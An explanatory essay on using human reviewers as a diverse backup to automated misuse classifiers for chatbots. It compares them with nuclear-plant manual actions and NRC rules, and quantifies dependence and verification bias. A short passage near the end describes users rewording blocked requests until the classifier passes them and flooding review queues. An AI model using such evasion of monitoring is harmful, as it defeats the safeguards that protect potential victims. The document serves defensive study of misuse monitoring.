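# Human reviewers as a diverse safeguard alongside automated misuse classifiers

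## How misuse review works and what makes two safeguards diverse

Misuse review means finding uses of an online service that break its rules and acting on them. AI companies and social media platforms both do it, using similar components. A misuse classifier is a model that scores prompts, outputs, posts or accounts for breaches of a usage policy. A human reviewer reads some of the cases the classifier flags and decides whether each one breaks the policy and what to do about it.

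Companies have reasons to want both automated classifiers and human reviewers. The classifiers that monitor Claude, Anthropic's AI model, must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). No staff could read that much, but people can weigh context. Safety arguments often also include the reviewer as a second, different safeguard, like a nuclear plant operator who can shut the reactor down by hand when the automatic system fails. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on how cases reach the reviewer.

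### One conversation, from score to verdict

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a former supervisor parks behind a warehouse at six every morning, and asks how long the police usually take to reach that street. The user may be planning an attack or writing a crime novel.

In this invented example, the classifier gives the conversation a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company has set thresholds in advance. The service blocks its reply if the score is above 0.9. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.9, the service lets the conversation continue but adds it to the review queue, the set of cases waiting for a human reviewer. Below 0.5, it takes no action. Our conversation therefore goes to the queue. Sending a case from automated handling to a person, or from one person to a more senior one, is called escalation.

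According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read the flagged ChatGPT exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. If the earlier messages are twenty pages of a novel, the reviewer can dismiss the case. If the user has spent two weeks asking about the supervisor's shifts and about weapons, the reviewer can find a violation, and OpenAI may then disable the account and any others the user holds. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured risk criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people.

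Most real pipelines have more automated steps before human review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two automated tiers for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier first decides only whether a message touches one of those subjects. If it does, a second model reasons about where the response falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. No person takes part in that decision, but an account that crosses a risk threshold may later get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one.

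Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has a longer review chain, in which several automated steps can drop a case before a person reads it. Classifiers assign severity levels to prompts and outputs. An algorithm then scores the customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to frequent or severe content and to repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards. A language model may review a sample of what these steps flag. Microsoft may bring in an employee if that automated review doesn't meet a confidence threshold or is unavailable.

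### Misses, false alarms and what a queue contains

The classifier and the reviewer can each make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful case that a safeguard lets through, such as a conversation that scores 0.3 and is never reviewed, even though the user was planning an attack. A false alarm is a harmless case that a safeguard marks as harmful, as when the classifier flags the novelist.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard catches. If 100 users plan attacks and the classifier flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90 percent. Prevalence is the share of cases in a given set that are harmful, so it depends heavily on the set. Harmful conversations might make up one in 100,000 of all conversations but one in ten of those in the review queue, because the classifier flags harmful conversations at a much higher rate than harmless ones.

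Reviewers can clear false alarms in the queue and catch some harm that automation alone would have let pass. At a score of 0.62, our example conversation was too uncertain for the service to block, but a person who reads the history may see that it warrants a ban. At 0.3, the conversation would not have entered the queue, so it would have needed another route to reach a reviewer.

### Other ways to reach a reviewer

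OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and notices from outside the company alongside its automated detection. Someone who receives a threat that a chatbot helped write can report it even if no classifier flagged it.

Appeals are another way to find errors, but they reveal only false alarms, such as wrongful bans, because people whose misuse was missed have no reason to appeal. Appeals can still be numerous. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for breaches of any of its terms, and received 398,000 appeals. It overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of those appealed.

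Investigators can search for misuse without waiting for a flag. Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for patterns that its existing detection might miss. The team compares account activity with typical usage, checks outside reports against internal data, and monitors social media and hacker forums. These searches can find misuse that detection missed, but they lead to cases that somebody already had reason to suspect.

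Finally, a company can give reviewers a random sample of all its traffic, including traffic that has not been flagged and that no one suspects. The sampling in Microsoft's pipeline instead draws on material that has already shown signs of abuse. Microsoft's reviewers can open a customer's prompts only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern of use. This restriction protects customers' privacy but rules out a random sample of all traffic.

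How open these routes are varies by company and by type of harm. On its page about child sexual exploitation, OpenAI writes that internal expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". By that description, abuse that the classifier misses does not reach the expert reviewers.

### Two breakers that stuck together

Reactor engineers have worked for decades on how to combine safeguards, and they have precise terms for it. Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), defines a channel as the connected hardware and software that turns one sensor signal into one protective action. In misuse review, the equivalent is one complete path from evidence to protective action. For example, a conversation, a classifier's score and a block make up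 one channel, while a user's report, a reviewer's reading and a ban make up another.

Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same job. It works well against random breakdowns, since two separate parts seldom break by chance at the same time. It protects much less against common-cause failure, in which two or more channels fail for one shared reason (Preckshot usually calls this common-mode failure). Engineers address this with diversity, a difference between channels that makes them unlikely to fail on the same case.

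The failure at Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, on February 25, 1983 illustrates all of this. Two circuit breakers in series fed the power that held the control rods out of the core, so opening either one would shut the reactor down. This redundancy had been useful before, when single breakers of this type stuck at Salem and at four other plants without preventing an automatic shutdown. This time, the water in a steam generator fell too low, the protection system signaled the breakers to open, and both stayed closed.

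According to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), the undervoltage attachment, the small part through which the automatic signal worked, had stuck in both breakers. The NRC's *Issue 75* traces the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Both attachments had been poorly maintained in the same way, so the second was no help when the first failed.

An operator then shut the Salem reactor down from the control room, after a delay of about 30 seconds according to the NRC's bulletin, or 25 seconds according to the plant's own account (Frahm, 1983, *Licensee Event Report*). The manual switch worked because its signal went to a second device in each breaker, the shunt trip, as well as to the undervoltage attachment. If the signal had gone only to the undervoltage attachments, the operator's correct decision would have had no effect, so the protection the operator added depended partly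 on the wiring.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* recounts a similar event three days earlier, on February 22, when both breakers failed and an operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. The successful shutdown revealed very little about which safeguard had produced it, and investigators concentrated on why the operator had acted and missed the double failure. The NRC later required plants of Salem's type to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip too, and required all plants to test their diverse trip features independently.

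### Six kinds of diversity, and where a reviewer fits

Preckshot divides diversity into six kinds.

| Kind | What differs between the channels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, install, calibrate or maintain them | Different technicians calibrate each set of instruments |
| Design | The approach to the same problem | Analog circuits in one channel, digital in the other |
| Software | The programs, and the teams that write them | Two separately written programs compute when to trip |
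| Functional | The physical action taken | Control rods in one, boron injection in the other |
| Signal | The quantity measured | Neutron flux in one, reactor pressure in the other |
| Equipment | The hardware | Computers with different processor architectures |

"Human diversity" in the first row means that different people are responsible for different pieces of equipment, so that one person's systematic mistake does not end up in all of them. It does not mean adding a person to a machine. Preckshot ranks the ways to achieve human diversity, from most to least effective: a different company, a different management team, different designers or programmers, and different testers and installers. An AI company would gain human diversity in this sense if it had two teams build two classifiers without sharing staff. OpenAI does something similar with two automated safeguards against biological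 misuse. It trains Astra to respond safely in a process separate from the training of its classifiers, in order to "decorrelate our safeguards".

The Salem operator is a closer counterpart to a reviewer who steps in when a classifier fails. Preckshot covers manual operator action in a separate guideline and accepts it as a diverse means only if the operator's information and time meet certain conditions.

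A person looks like an ideal second channel. Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010) asked how much diversity is enough in *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*. They sorted their strategies mainly by technology and used analog and digital equipment as the example of a fundamental difference. A person and a neural network presumably differ more than analog and digital equipment do.

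Preckshot warns, however, that diversity is no substitute for independence, and that an analyst must assume diverse elements will fail simultaneously if they are not independent. The report also gives examples of things that are less different than they appear. Two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board. Some data, which Preckshot calls very sparse, suggest that separate programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes.

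A human reviewer and an automated classifier can miss the same misuse if they rely on the same input or policy. If the reviewer reads only the message that the classifier scored, the two have no signal diversity, even though a person and a neural network process the message differently. A reviewer who also sees the account's history or a victim's report adds some. The written policy can also be a common cause of failure. If it overlooks a type of harm, a classifier and a reviewer trained to apply it may both let that harm through.

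### Selection and priming

The most direct links, though, run from the classifier to the reviewer. The Salem operator could learn that the reactor should have tripped even though the breakers had not opened. A reviewer who sees only what the classifier has flagged is in a much weaker position, because the cases the classifier misses are the ones that need a backup, and the reviewer never sees them.

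The classifier can also affect how reviewers read the cases they receive. Microsoft describes its human reviewers as employees who "either confirm or correct" the system's classification. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it shows reviewers a verdict before they have formed their own. Priming occurs when a reviewer's verdict is influenced by seeing the classifier's label, score or explanation, or merely by knowing that the system flagged the case. A reviewer who first sees the label "planning violence" may find the question about police response times sinister, while a reader without the label would have thought of a novel. Blind review removes this influence by hiding the classifier's output from the reviewer.

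Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of judging the evidence oneself. For example, if the software highlights a rude joke but not a line about the supervisor's parking space, a reviewer may clear the joke and close the case without considering the other line.

Selection and automation bias both create dependence, meaning that reviewers are more likely to miss a harmful case when the classifier has missed it. Priming can also create dependence when the classifier's label is reassuring. Dependence reduces the credit that reviewers can be given in a safety argument, which is the factor by which adding them reduces the number of missed harmful cases. If 100 harmful cases would get through without reviewers and 20 get through with them, the credit is five. Justifying such a number requires knowing how much reviewers can still catch when the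 classifier selects their cases, and how independent their judgment remains once they have seen its verdict.

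## When plant engineers count a human as a backup

Nuclear regulators do let a plant count its operators as a backup, but the plant has to show that they could do the job. The American rules took shape in 1993, as designers were putting computers into reactor protection systems. If every redundant channel runs the same software, one programming mistake can disable them all, and the NRC's staff considered such mistakes a credible cause of failure. The Commission that heads the agency approved a position in four points, which Preckshot reprints. In outline:

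1. The applicant must assess the plant's defenses and show that it has dealt with their vulnerability to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must analyse each such failure together with each event in the plant's accident analysis, using realistic assumptions.
3. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the diverse means too.
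4. The main control room must have displays and controls for monitoring the plant and starting critical safety functions by hand. These must be independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

Manual action can serve as the diverse means in point 3 if operators have enough time and information. Point 4 makes that realistic, because an operator who had to read the plant's state from the failed computer and send commands through it would not be a backup.

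People are worth counting as a backup because they can handle surprises. Preckshot describes monitoring by operators as the slowest layer of defense but also the most flexible, since people with information, time and means can work out a response that nobody programmed. But they need accurate sensors as much as the machines do, and Preckshot sets four conditions for relying on them. The failure must not impair any part of the manual action, including the displays it depends on. The operator must have enough information, and enough time to analyse, decide and act. The operator must also have enough information and time to notice and correct reasonably likely mistakes.

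### What the NRC now accepts

The Commission revised its position in May 2023. Applicants may now argue from risk, for instance by showing that a particular failure adds too little danger to need a backup. They may also propose an alternative to the control-room displays if the plant would be equally safe. Manual action still counts if it comes within an acceptable time. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the agency's staff in judging such claims, and its section 3.2.2 has four criteria for a manual action:

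- The applicant has validated the action as feasible and reliable through a recognised human-factors process. Roughly, crews can do it in the time they have, and they do it correctly again and again.
- The equipment that supports the action is diverse from the automatic equipment, so that one failure is unlikely to disable both.
- Operators can get to that equipment during the event, and it is of adequate quality and works in the conditions they would face.
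- The displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

To serve as a diverse backup, manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the common-cause failure could affect. Suppose a computer reads the sensors and signals the breakers to open. If the manual button is just another input to that computer, it does nothing when the software freezes, whereas a button wired straight to the breakers still works. The operator's switch at Salem worked because its signal reached the shunt trip, a part that had not stuck.

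An automatic system can override an operator's command even when the manual button is well placed. Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020), commenting on an earlier draft of the guidance, objected to a rule that gave the primary system priority over its backup whenever the primary was operable and available. A system with a hidden fault looks operable, so it could block the backup's command. The company wanted priority to go to whichever command puts the plant in a safe state. The 2024 version gives priority to safety and protection functions when systems share equipment.

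The NRC's guidance also covers annunciators, the control-room alarms that alert operators when something needs attention. A fault in digital annunciators may leave every protective function intact but still keep operators from acting, because nothing alerts them. For a worst-case estimate, the analyst sets the probability of operator failure to 1. A lower figure needs a technical justification, such as other indicators from which the operators could diagnose the problem. This passage bears most directly on misuse review, where human reviewers usually rely on the classifier to alert them.

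### Time available and time required

In the human-factors chapter of its review plan, the NRC (2016) explains how to check the timing. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave during the event. The time required comes from breaking the operators' task into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, and it includes time for diagnosis, communication and travel.

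The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible operator error. Suppose the crew has 25 minutes before damage begins, the task takes 10, and the error that takes longest to correct, opening the wrong procedure, adds 8. The action fits because the total is 18 minutes. But the margin between the time available and the time required is only 15 minutes, and the NRC's staff review an action more closely when that margin is less than about 30. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has a similar threshold. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* works from a 30-minute design assumption and treats operator actions within that period as a separate matter for assessment.

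Crews must then test the estimates by performing the action in real time on a simulator of their plant, in scenarios that include a range of digital failures and broken displays or controls. At an operating plant, every crew takes part. The average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time, plus the margin, must fit within the time available, so one slow crew can fail the test even if the average is fast. If the crews can't manage it, the applicant should consider automating the action. Even if they can, the plant must monitor whether they keep the skill as equipment, procedures and training change. For manual actions during fires, the NRC also asks for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out as much of the action as possible.

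### Answering an alarm in a chemical plant

Chemical plants and refineries use a simpler scheme, in which engineers count independent protection layers. Each layer should be able to stop an accident by itself, and an operator's response to an alarm can be one of them. By convention, engineers usually give that response a failure probability of 0.1, which cuts the estimated accident rate tenfold. The alarm has to be independent of whatever went wrong. If a broken sensor lets a tank overheat and the same sensor drives the alarm, the operator gets no warning, so engineers can't count the response as a layer.

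*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on the engineering site Control.com, describes the other conditions. The response counts only if testing and training show that operators can consistently act in time, and standards call for a response within 10 to 15 minutes. If the process would run away in 10 seconds, the plant needs an automatic shutdown. To claim more than the usual credit, engineers need a human reliability analysis, a structured estimate of how often people will err. The 0.1 is a rule of thumb for what happens after an alarm has sounded.

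### Putting a number on dependence

Preckshot warns that an engineer can't simply multiply the failure rates of two safeguards that might fail together. Human reliability analysts have a standard way to adjust the calculation. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) is the standard account of one such method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Part of it covers how likely someone who has failed at one task is to fail at the next.

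The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula, shown here as restated in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). In the formulas, k is the chance of failing the second task when nothing links it to the first. The last column applies the formulas to a person who misses 20 percent of cases when working alone.

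| Dependence | Chance of failing after a first failure | If k = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Every formula is a weighted average of k and 1, where 1 means certain failure. At high dependence the weights are equal. Half the time the second task fails along with the first, and in the other half the person fails at the usual rate of 20 percent, for a total of 50 plus 10, or 60 percent. The credit for a reviewer backing up a classifier would drop from 5 to about 1.7.

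The formulas also limit how much skill can help. Even if the person never errs alone (k = 0), the chance of failing after a first failure is 5 percent at low dependence, 14 percent at moderate and 50 percent at high. A flawless reviewer with high dependence on the classifier would therefore earn a credit of two. Better training would help very little until the company reduced the dependence.

According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann assigned these weights without a documented technical basis and recommended updating them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. In one pair of steps, two of 15 students failed the first and both failed the second, which gives a dependence of 100 percent. In another pair, five failed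 the first step and only one of them failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20 percent. The estimates for the other six pairs they list fall between these values or match the higher one, and all eight estimates are well above the 5 percent that THERP assumes for low dependence.

This evidence is thin, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. Each figure rests on one or two double failures, and the list includes only pairs with a double failure, so it may make dependence look more common than it is. THERP was also built for one human action following another, so using it for a person who follows a classifier is an extension, and the table is best read as a range of possibilities. The NRC has since developed a model that examines how a first human failure changes the context of later actions.

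### A misuse reviewer under the same rules

A company that wanted this kind of credit for its reviewers would first have to say which classifier failure they are supposed to cover, because a single figure for "human review" would hide the difference between conversations the classifier flags and those it misses. In the example of the user asking about a former supervisor, a score of 0.62 put the conversation in the queue, so the reviewer was in much the same position as a chemical plant operator responding to an alarm. A score of 0.3 would not have queued it. The cautious assumption in that case is that the reviewer fails with probability 1, unless a user report or an investigator's search brings the conversation to review.

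The best evidence that human reviewers and the classifier fail on different cases would be a set of harmful cases that the classifier missed and the company found in some other way, with a record of how many the reviewers had already caught in their normal work. Most review records can't provide this because they start only once a case has been flagged. OpenAI's expert reviewers of child sexual exploitation see only flagged cases, so they wouldn't count as a backup for harmful cases the classifier fails to flag.

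**Independent displays.** Reviewers need to see the original conversation and the account's history from a source the classifier does not filter. The company could test this by feeding the review tool wrong scores and checking what reviewers still see. A tool falls short if it opens on the passage the classifier highlighted and leaves the rest a few clicks away. The NRC notes that when a reactor safety system starts only partly but its display indicates success, operators may take longer to sort out the problem than if nothing had started. Similarly, a highlighted joke could distract a reviewer from a threat.

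Displays can also steer a decision. Under the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2008), software may recommend a procedure but the operator must choose it, and the software should pause where a step needs significant judgment or information the computer lacks. Microsoft's reviewers also start from a recommendation, a classification they confirm or correct, and whether they make their own choice depends on how closely they read before confirming.

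A reviewer's controls should still work when the classifier fails, so a ban should take effect whatever the classifier's score. A simple test would be to set a dummy account's score to zero, then see whether a reviewer can find the account, open the evidence and suspend it. Microsoft's privacy restriction would stop its employees from opening the evidence if nothing had marked the customer as suspicious, which limits how much credit human review can get as a backup. Any automated step that drops cases before a person reads them also limits that credit, because it gives the machine priority over its backup.

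**Feasible and reliable action.** Companies could run the equivalent of a simulator test by slipping known harmful cases into the ordinary queue, giving some of them misleadingly low scores, and measuring every reviewer's performance at normal working speed. They are more likely to have figures on reversed bans, which reveal only false alarms, or on how often reviewers agree with the classifier. High agreement is weak evidence of reliability, because reviewers who share the classifier's blind spots will agree with it even when it misses harmful cases.

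**Enough time.** Whether a reviewer can act in time depends on the harm. A chatbot replies in seconds, so if the reply itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, a reviewer who reads it an hour later is too late to stop it. Such a reply needs an automatic block, just as the reaction that runs away in 10 seconds needs an automatic safeguard. If a user spends two weeks planning an attack, a reviewer may have days. The time required must include the wait in the queue and any escalation, measured when staffing is at its lowest, as in the NRC's analysis. It should also include a margin for a likely mistake, such as sending the case to the wrong team.

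A control-room operator who presses the wrong button can see that the water level is still falling and correct the mistake. A reviewer who dismisses a harmful case usually gets no such signal, because the dismissal closes the case. A second reading of dismissed cases would show how often reviewers dismiss harmful ones, and would also count as a safeguard if it came soon enough to prevent the harm.

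A new classifier, policy or review screen can change which cases reach human reviewers and what they see. The company would have to repeat its tests after such changes, much as a plant keeps checking its crews.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a steam generator, a user can change their behavior to get past the protection system. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it until it goes through, and wording that looks innocent enough to fool the classifier may well fool a reviewer too. Attackers could also flood the review queue with harmless conversations that trip the classifier, leaving reviewers less time for the rest. Evidence from last year's misuse that the classifier and reviewers fail independently may therefore not hold for this year's. A company would need testers who try to defeat both together, a requirement with no real counterpart in the NRC's criteria for manual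 action.

A plant applicant also has a list of events to analyse in the accident analysis, and instruments show whether the reactor has tripped. AI companies have no complete list of the ways people might misuse a chatbot, and no instrument that shows whether a user who asks about police response times for a novel is really writing one. Reviewers may disagree about a case even with unlimited time and the full history, so someone must decide which cases were harmful before anyone can measure how many the reviewers missed.

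AI companies can more easily test their human backup against real failures, though, because classifiers routinely miss things. The NRC treats common-cause failures from hidden digital design defects as so unlikely that plants aren't normally designed for them, and its staff hold that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely they are. An AI company with enough traffic, and permission to read a random sample of it, could collect real misses and count how many its reviewers catch. For rare harms, the sample would have to be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90 percent of those, the company would have to check about a million conversations on average to find a single miss.

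## What reviewers can catch when a classifier selects their cases

Suppose a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and judge 80 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones to be harmful.

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the classifier's verdict doesn't influence the reviewers' verdicts, which makes the reviewers look better than they otherwise would. Any shortfall therefore comes only from how the cases were selected. Its size depends on what the company does with the reviewers' answers.

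### When a person must confirm every flag

Suppose the company acts only after a reviewer confirms the violation. Reviewers confirm 72 of the 90 harmful conversations that the classifier flagged and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. False alarms fall from 1,000 to 50, which spares many users from being wrongly banned. But misses rise from 10 to 28, because the reviewers dismiss 18 harmful conversations that the classifier caught and never see the 10 that it missed.

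Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety argument, 20 percent of 10 percent, would give an estimate of 2 misses a day, which is too low by a factor of 14. The multiplication applies to a different arrangement, in which reviewers read all million conversations and the company acts if either the classifier or a reviewer finds harm. Reviewers would then catch 8 of the classifier's 10 misses. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, they would also mark about 50,000 harmless conversations a day as harmful, though the rate would presumably be lower because ordinary traffic looks less suspicious than what the classifier flags.

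Medical statisticians have names for both arrangements. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe an OR rule, under which one positive test is enough for a diagnosis, and an AND rule, which needs two. If the tests err independently, the sensitivities are:

- OR rule: 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 98 percent
- AND rule: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent

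When only patients with a positive first test get the second one, the OR rule cannot be used. A patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however sensitive it is.

Fanshawe and colleagues analyze data on 1,309 patients in Oxford who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer, and the first test found nine of them while raising 129 false alarms. Requiring both tests to be positive would have cut the false alarms to 63 and the cancers found to eight. If the tests were independent, accepting a positive on either one should have raised sensitivity from 90 to 99 percent. It would have stayed at 90, because the repeat test missed the same cancer as the first. One patient is little evidence of whether the two tests tend to miss the same cancers. But whatever the sample, requiring two positives can't find more cases than requiring only one.

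In the chatbot example, the credit for human confirmation is 10 divided by 28, or about 0.4. A credit below one means that adding reviewers increases the number of missed harmful cases. Better reviewer training could at most reduce misses to 10 and raise the credit to one.

### When reviewers get the uncertain cases

Reviewers do add detection if the classifier acts alone on the clear cases and sends them the doubtful ones. Suppose it blocks 70 of 100 harmful conversations and queues another 20 for review, while the last 10 score too low to be reviewed. The reviewers catch 16 of the 20, which reduces misses from 30 to 14, a credit of about 2.1. Multiplying the two miss rates would give a credit of 5, because these reviewers miss only one in five of the harmful cases they see.

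Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company sets a high threshold for automatic removal. When its software is less sure, it may show a post to fewer people or flag it for more review.

If b is the share of the classifier's misses that reach reviewers, and s is the reviewers' sensitivity, the credit in such a system is 1 / (1 − b × s).

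| Share of the classifier's misses that reach reviewers | Credit if reviewers catch 80% | Credit if reviewers catch everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds (the example) | 2.1 | 3 |
| Nine tenths | 3.6 | 10 |
| All | 5 | No misses left |

In the example, flawless reviewers would raise the credit from 2.1 to 3. Keeping the original reviewers but widening the band to include nine tenths of the classifier's misses would raise it to 3.6. The wider band would also make the queue longer and increase its share of harmless conversations, since most harmless traffic has low scores. That change in the mix can itself affect how reviewers judge.

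The credit also depends on what the company would do without reviewers. The figure of 2.1 applies only if it would let conversations in the band continue. If it would block the whole band, the classifier alone would miss 10, and adding reviewers would raise misses to 14. The case for human review would then depend on reducing false alarms, because most of the 1,000 harmless flagged conversations are probably in the band, and the company would block all of those automatically. Anyone who credits reviewers in a safety argument therefore has to state how the company would handle doubtful cases without them.

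### Blocking a reply and banning an account

The 16 catches may come too late, because the chatbot keeps answering while a conversation waits for review. Facebook (2019) gives four reasons why people see harmful content on its site: someone detects or reports it only after others have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, the company wrongly leaves it up, or nobody detects or reports it at all. The 4 harmful conversations that reviewers dismiss fall under the third reason, and the 10 they never see fall under the fourth. If the chatbot's reply is itself the harm, the 16 catches count as delays, all 30 dangerous replies have gone out, and the credit for preventing them is one. To do better, the service would have to hold each doubtful reply until a person had read it.

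If the harm takes weeks to develop, all 16 catches count in full, but the reviewer is then judging a whole account rather than one reply. Reviewing whole accounts can recover some of the conversations the classifier missed. Suppose 4 of the 10 low-scoring conversations came from users who also had a conversation in the queue. A reviewer who opened those users' accounts could find these 4, but not the other 6.

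Which accounts reviewers read depends on how the company selects them. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) compared selecting accounts by their number of flagged replies with selecting them by their proportion of flagged replies. The top 25 accounts by number produced about 76 percent of all flagged replies, but on held-out data, the accounts selected by proportion had flag rates 1.7 to 1.9 times as high as those selected by number. A list based on counts could easily miss someone who uses a service rarely and mostly to plan harm. Neither rule can find an account that the classifier has never flagged.

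### Reports and random samples

If other people reported 2 of the 10 low-scoring conversations and reviewers confirmed them at their usual rate, average misses would fall from 14 to 12.4 and the credit would rise from 2.1 to 2.4.

Facebook once depended on user reports to find hate speech. When it began publishing figures, its software had found only 23.6 percent of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, according to Rosen, and by 2021 the share was over 97 percent. Reports are also an unreliable measure of how much violating content remains. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the number of confirmed reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with how much violating content users saw. They note that some users don't report content they went looking for.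 Underreporting is likely to be worse for chatbots, since a user planning an attack may be the only person who sees the conversation.

A random sample finds far less harm. The example service has 998,910 unflagged conversations a day, 10 of them harmful. If reviewers read one in every 1,000, they read about 1,000 a day and come across a missed case about once in 100 days. The classifier misses 1,000 harmful conversations in that time. The sample is close to useless for stopping harm, but it is useful for measurement.

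Even as a measurement, sampling is easily distorted, because false alarms far outnumber the rare real cases. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, reviewers would wrongly mark about 50 sampled conversations a day, or 5,000 for each real case the classifier missed. Careful readers who erred on only one harmless conversation in 1,000 would still produce 100 false alarms for each one. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation for content of which 0.1 percent breaks a policy, and find that a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is enough to make about half of the apparent violations false. Meta, Facebook's owner, may have two people label each sampled item and a third settle disagreements, according to *Prevalence*, its page on how it samples what users see.

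Pinterest samples an item more often if it has many views or a high risk score, then corrects for this by weighting, so that an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one tenth as much. Every item has some chance of being selected. Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The same gain on the chatbot's unflagged traffic would cut the wait for a missed case from 100 days to between 9 and 17.

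That is probably too hopeful, because the tilt works when violating items tend to have high scores, and the classifier scored these conversations low. A stronger tilt can also increase uncertainty. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the strongest tilt gave a margin of uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as a moderate one, because a few low-scoring violations carried very large weights.

### Why flagged cases cannot reveal the misses

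A company can't tell how many harmful conversations a classifier misses by looking only at the cases reviewers have already read, though this would take much less work. The classifier's flags selected those cases, so it will appear to have caught every harmful conversation on record, whether it missed 10 a day or 10,000.

Rosen conceded that Facebook's figure of 97 percent "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta's *Precision* describes a newer measure with the same limit. Meta estimates the measure from content it has already acted on, so the measure can show wrongful removals but not missed violations.

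In medicine this is verification bias. Doctors mostly order the definitive test for patients whose screening test was abnormal, so studies based on those patients make screening look more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, and Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In their invented example, 500 people have a scan:

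- Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50.
- Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91 percent. The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of the 100 abnormal scans is about 67 cases, and one eighth of the 400 normal scans is 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57 percent.

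The correction needs some verified negatives, and when they include few misses, one more or one fewer can change the result substantially. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases of disease, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 percent. It would have been 87 percent with one case and 100 percent with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70 percent.

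The method also assumes that only the test result influenced who was verified. User reports violate that assumption. Suppose a company reads 50 reported conversations that the classifier hadn't flagged and finds 10 harmful. Applying that 20 percent rate to all unflagged traffic would produce an estimate of about 200,000 missed harmful conversations a day, when the service has only 100 harmful ones in total.

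A related problem arises in bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017. Banning a user for misuse has the same effect, because the company never learns what the user would have done next.

Correcting for this statistically is hard because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file. Then *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers, and needs further assumptions to narrow it to one. Most corrections also assume that every case had some chance of being labeled, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes as rarely reasonable. With a fixed threshold, low-scoring conversations have no chance of being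 labeled unless reviewers also see a random sample, however small.

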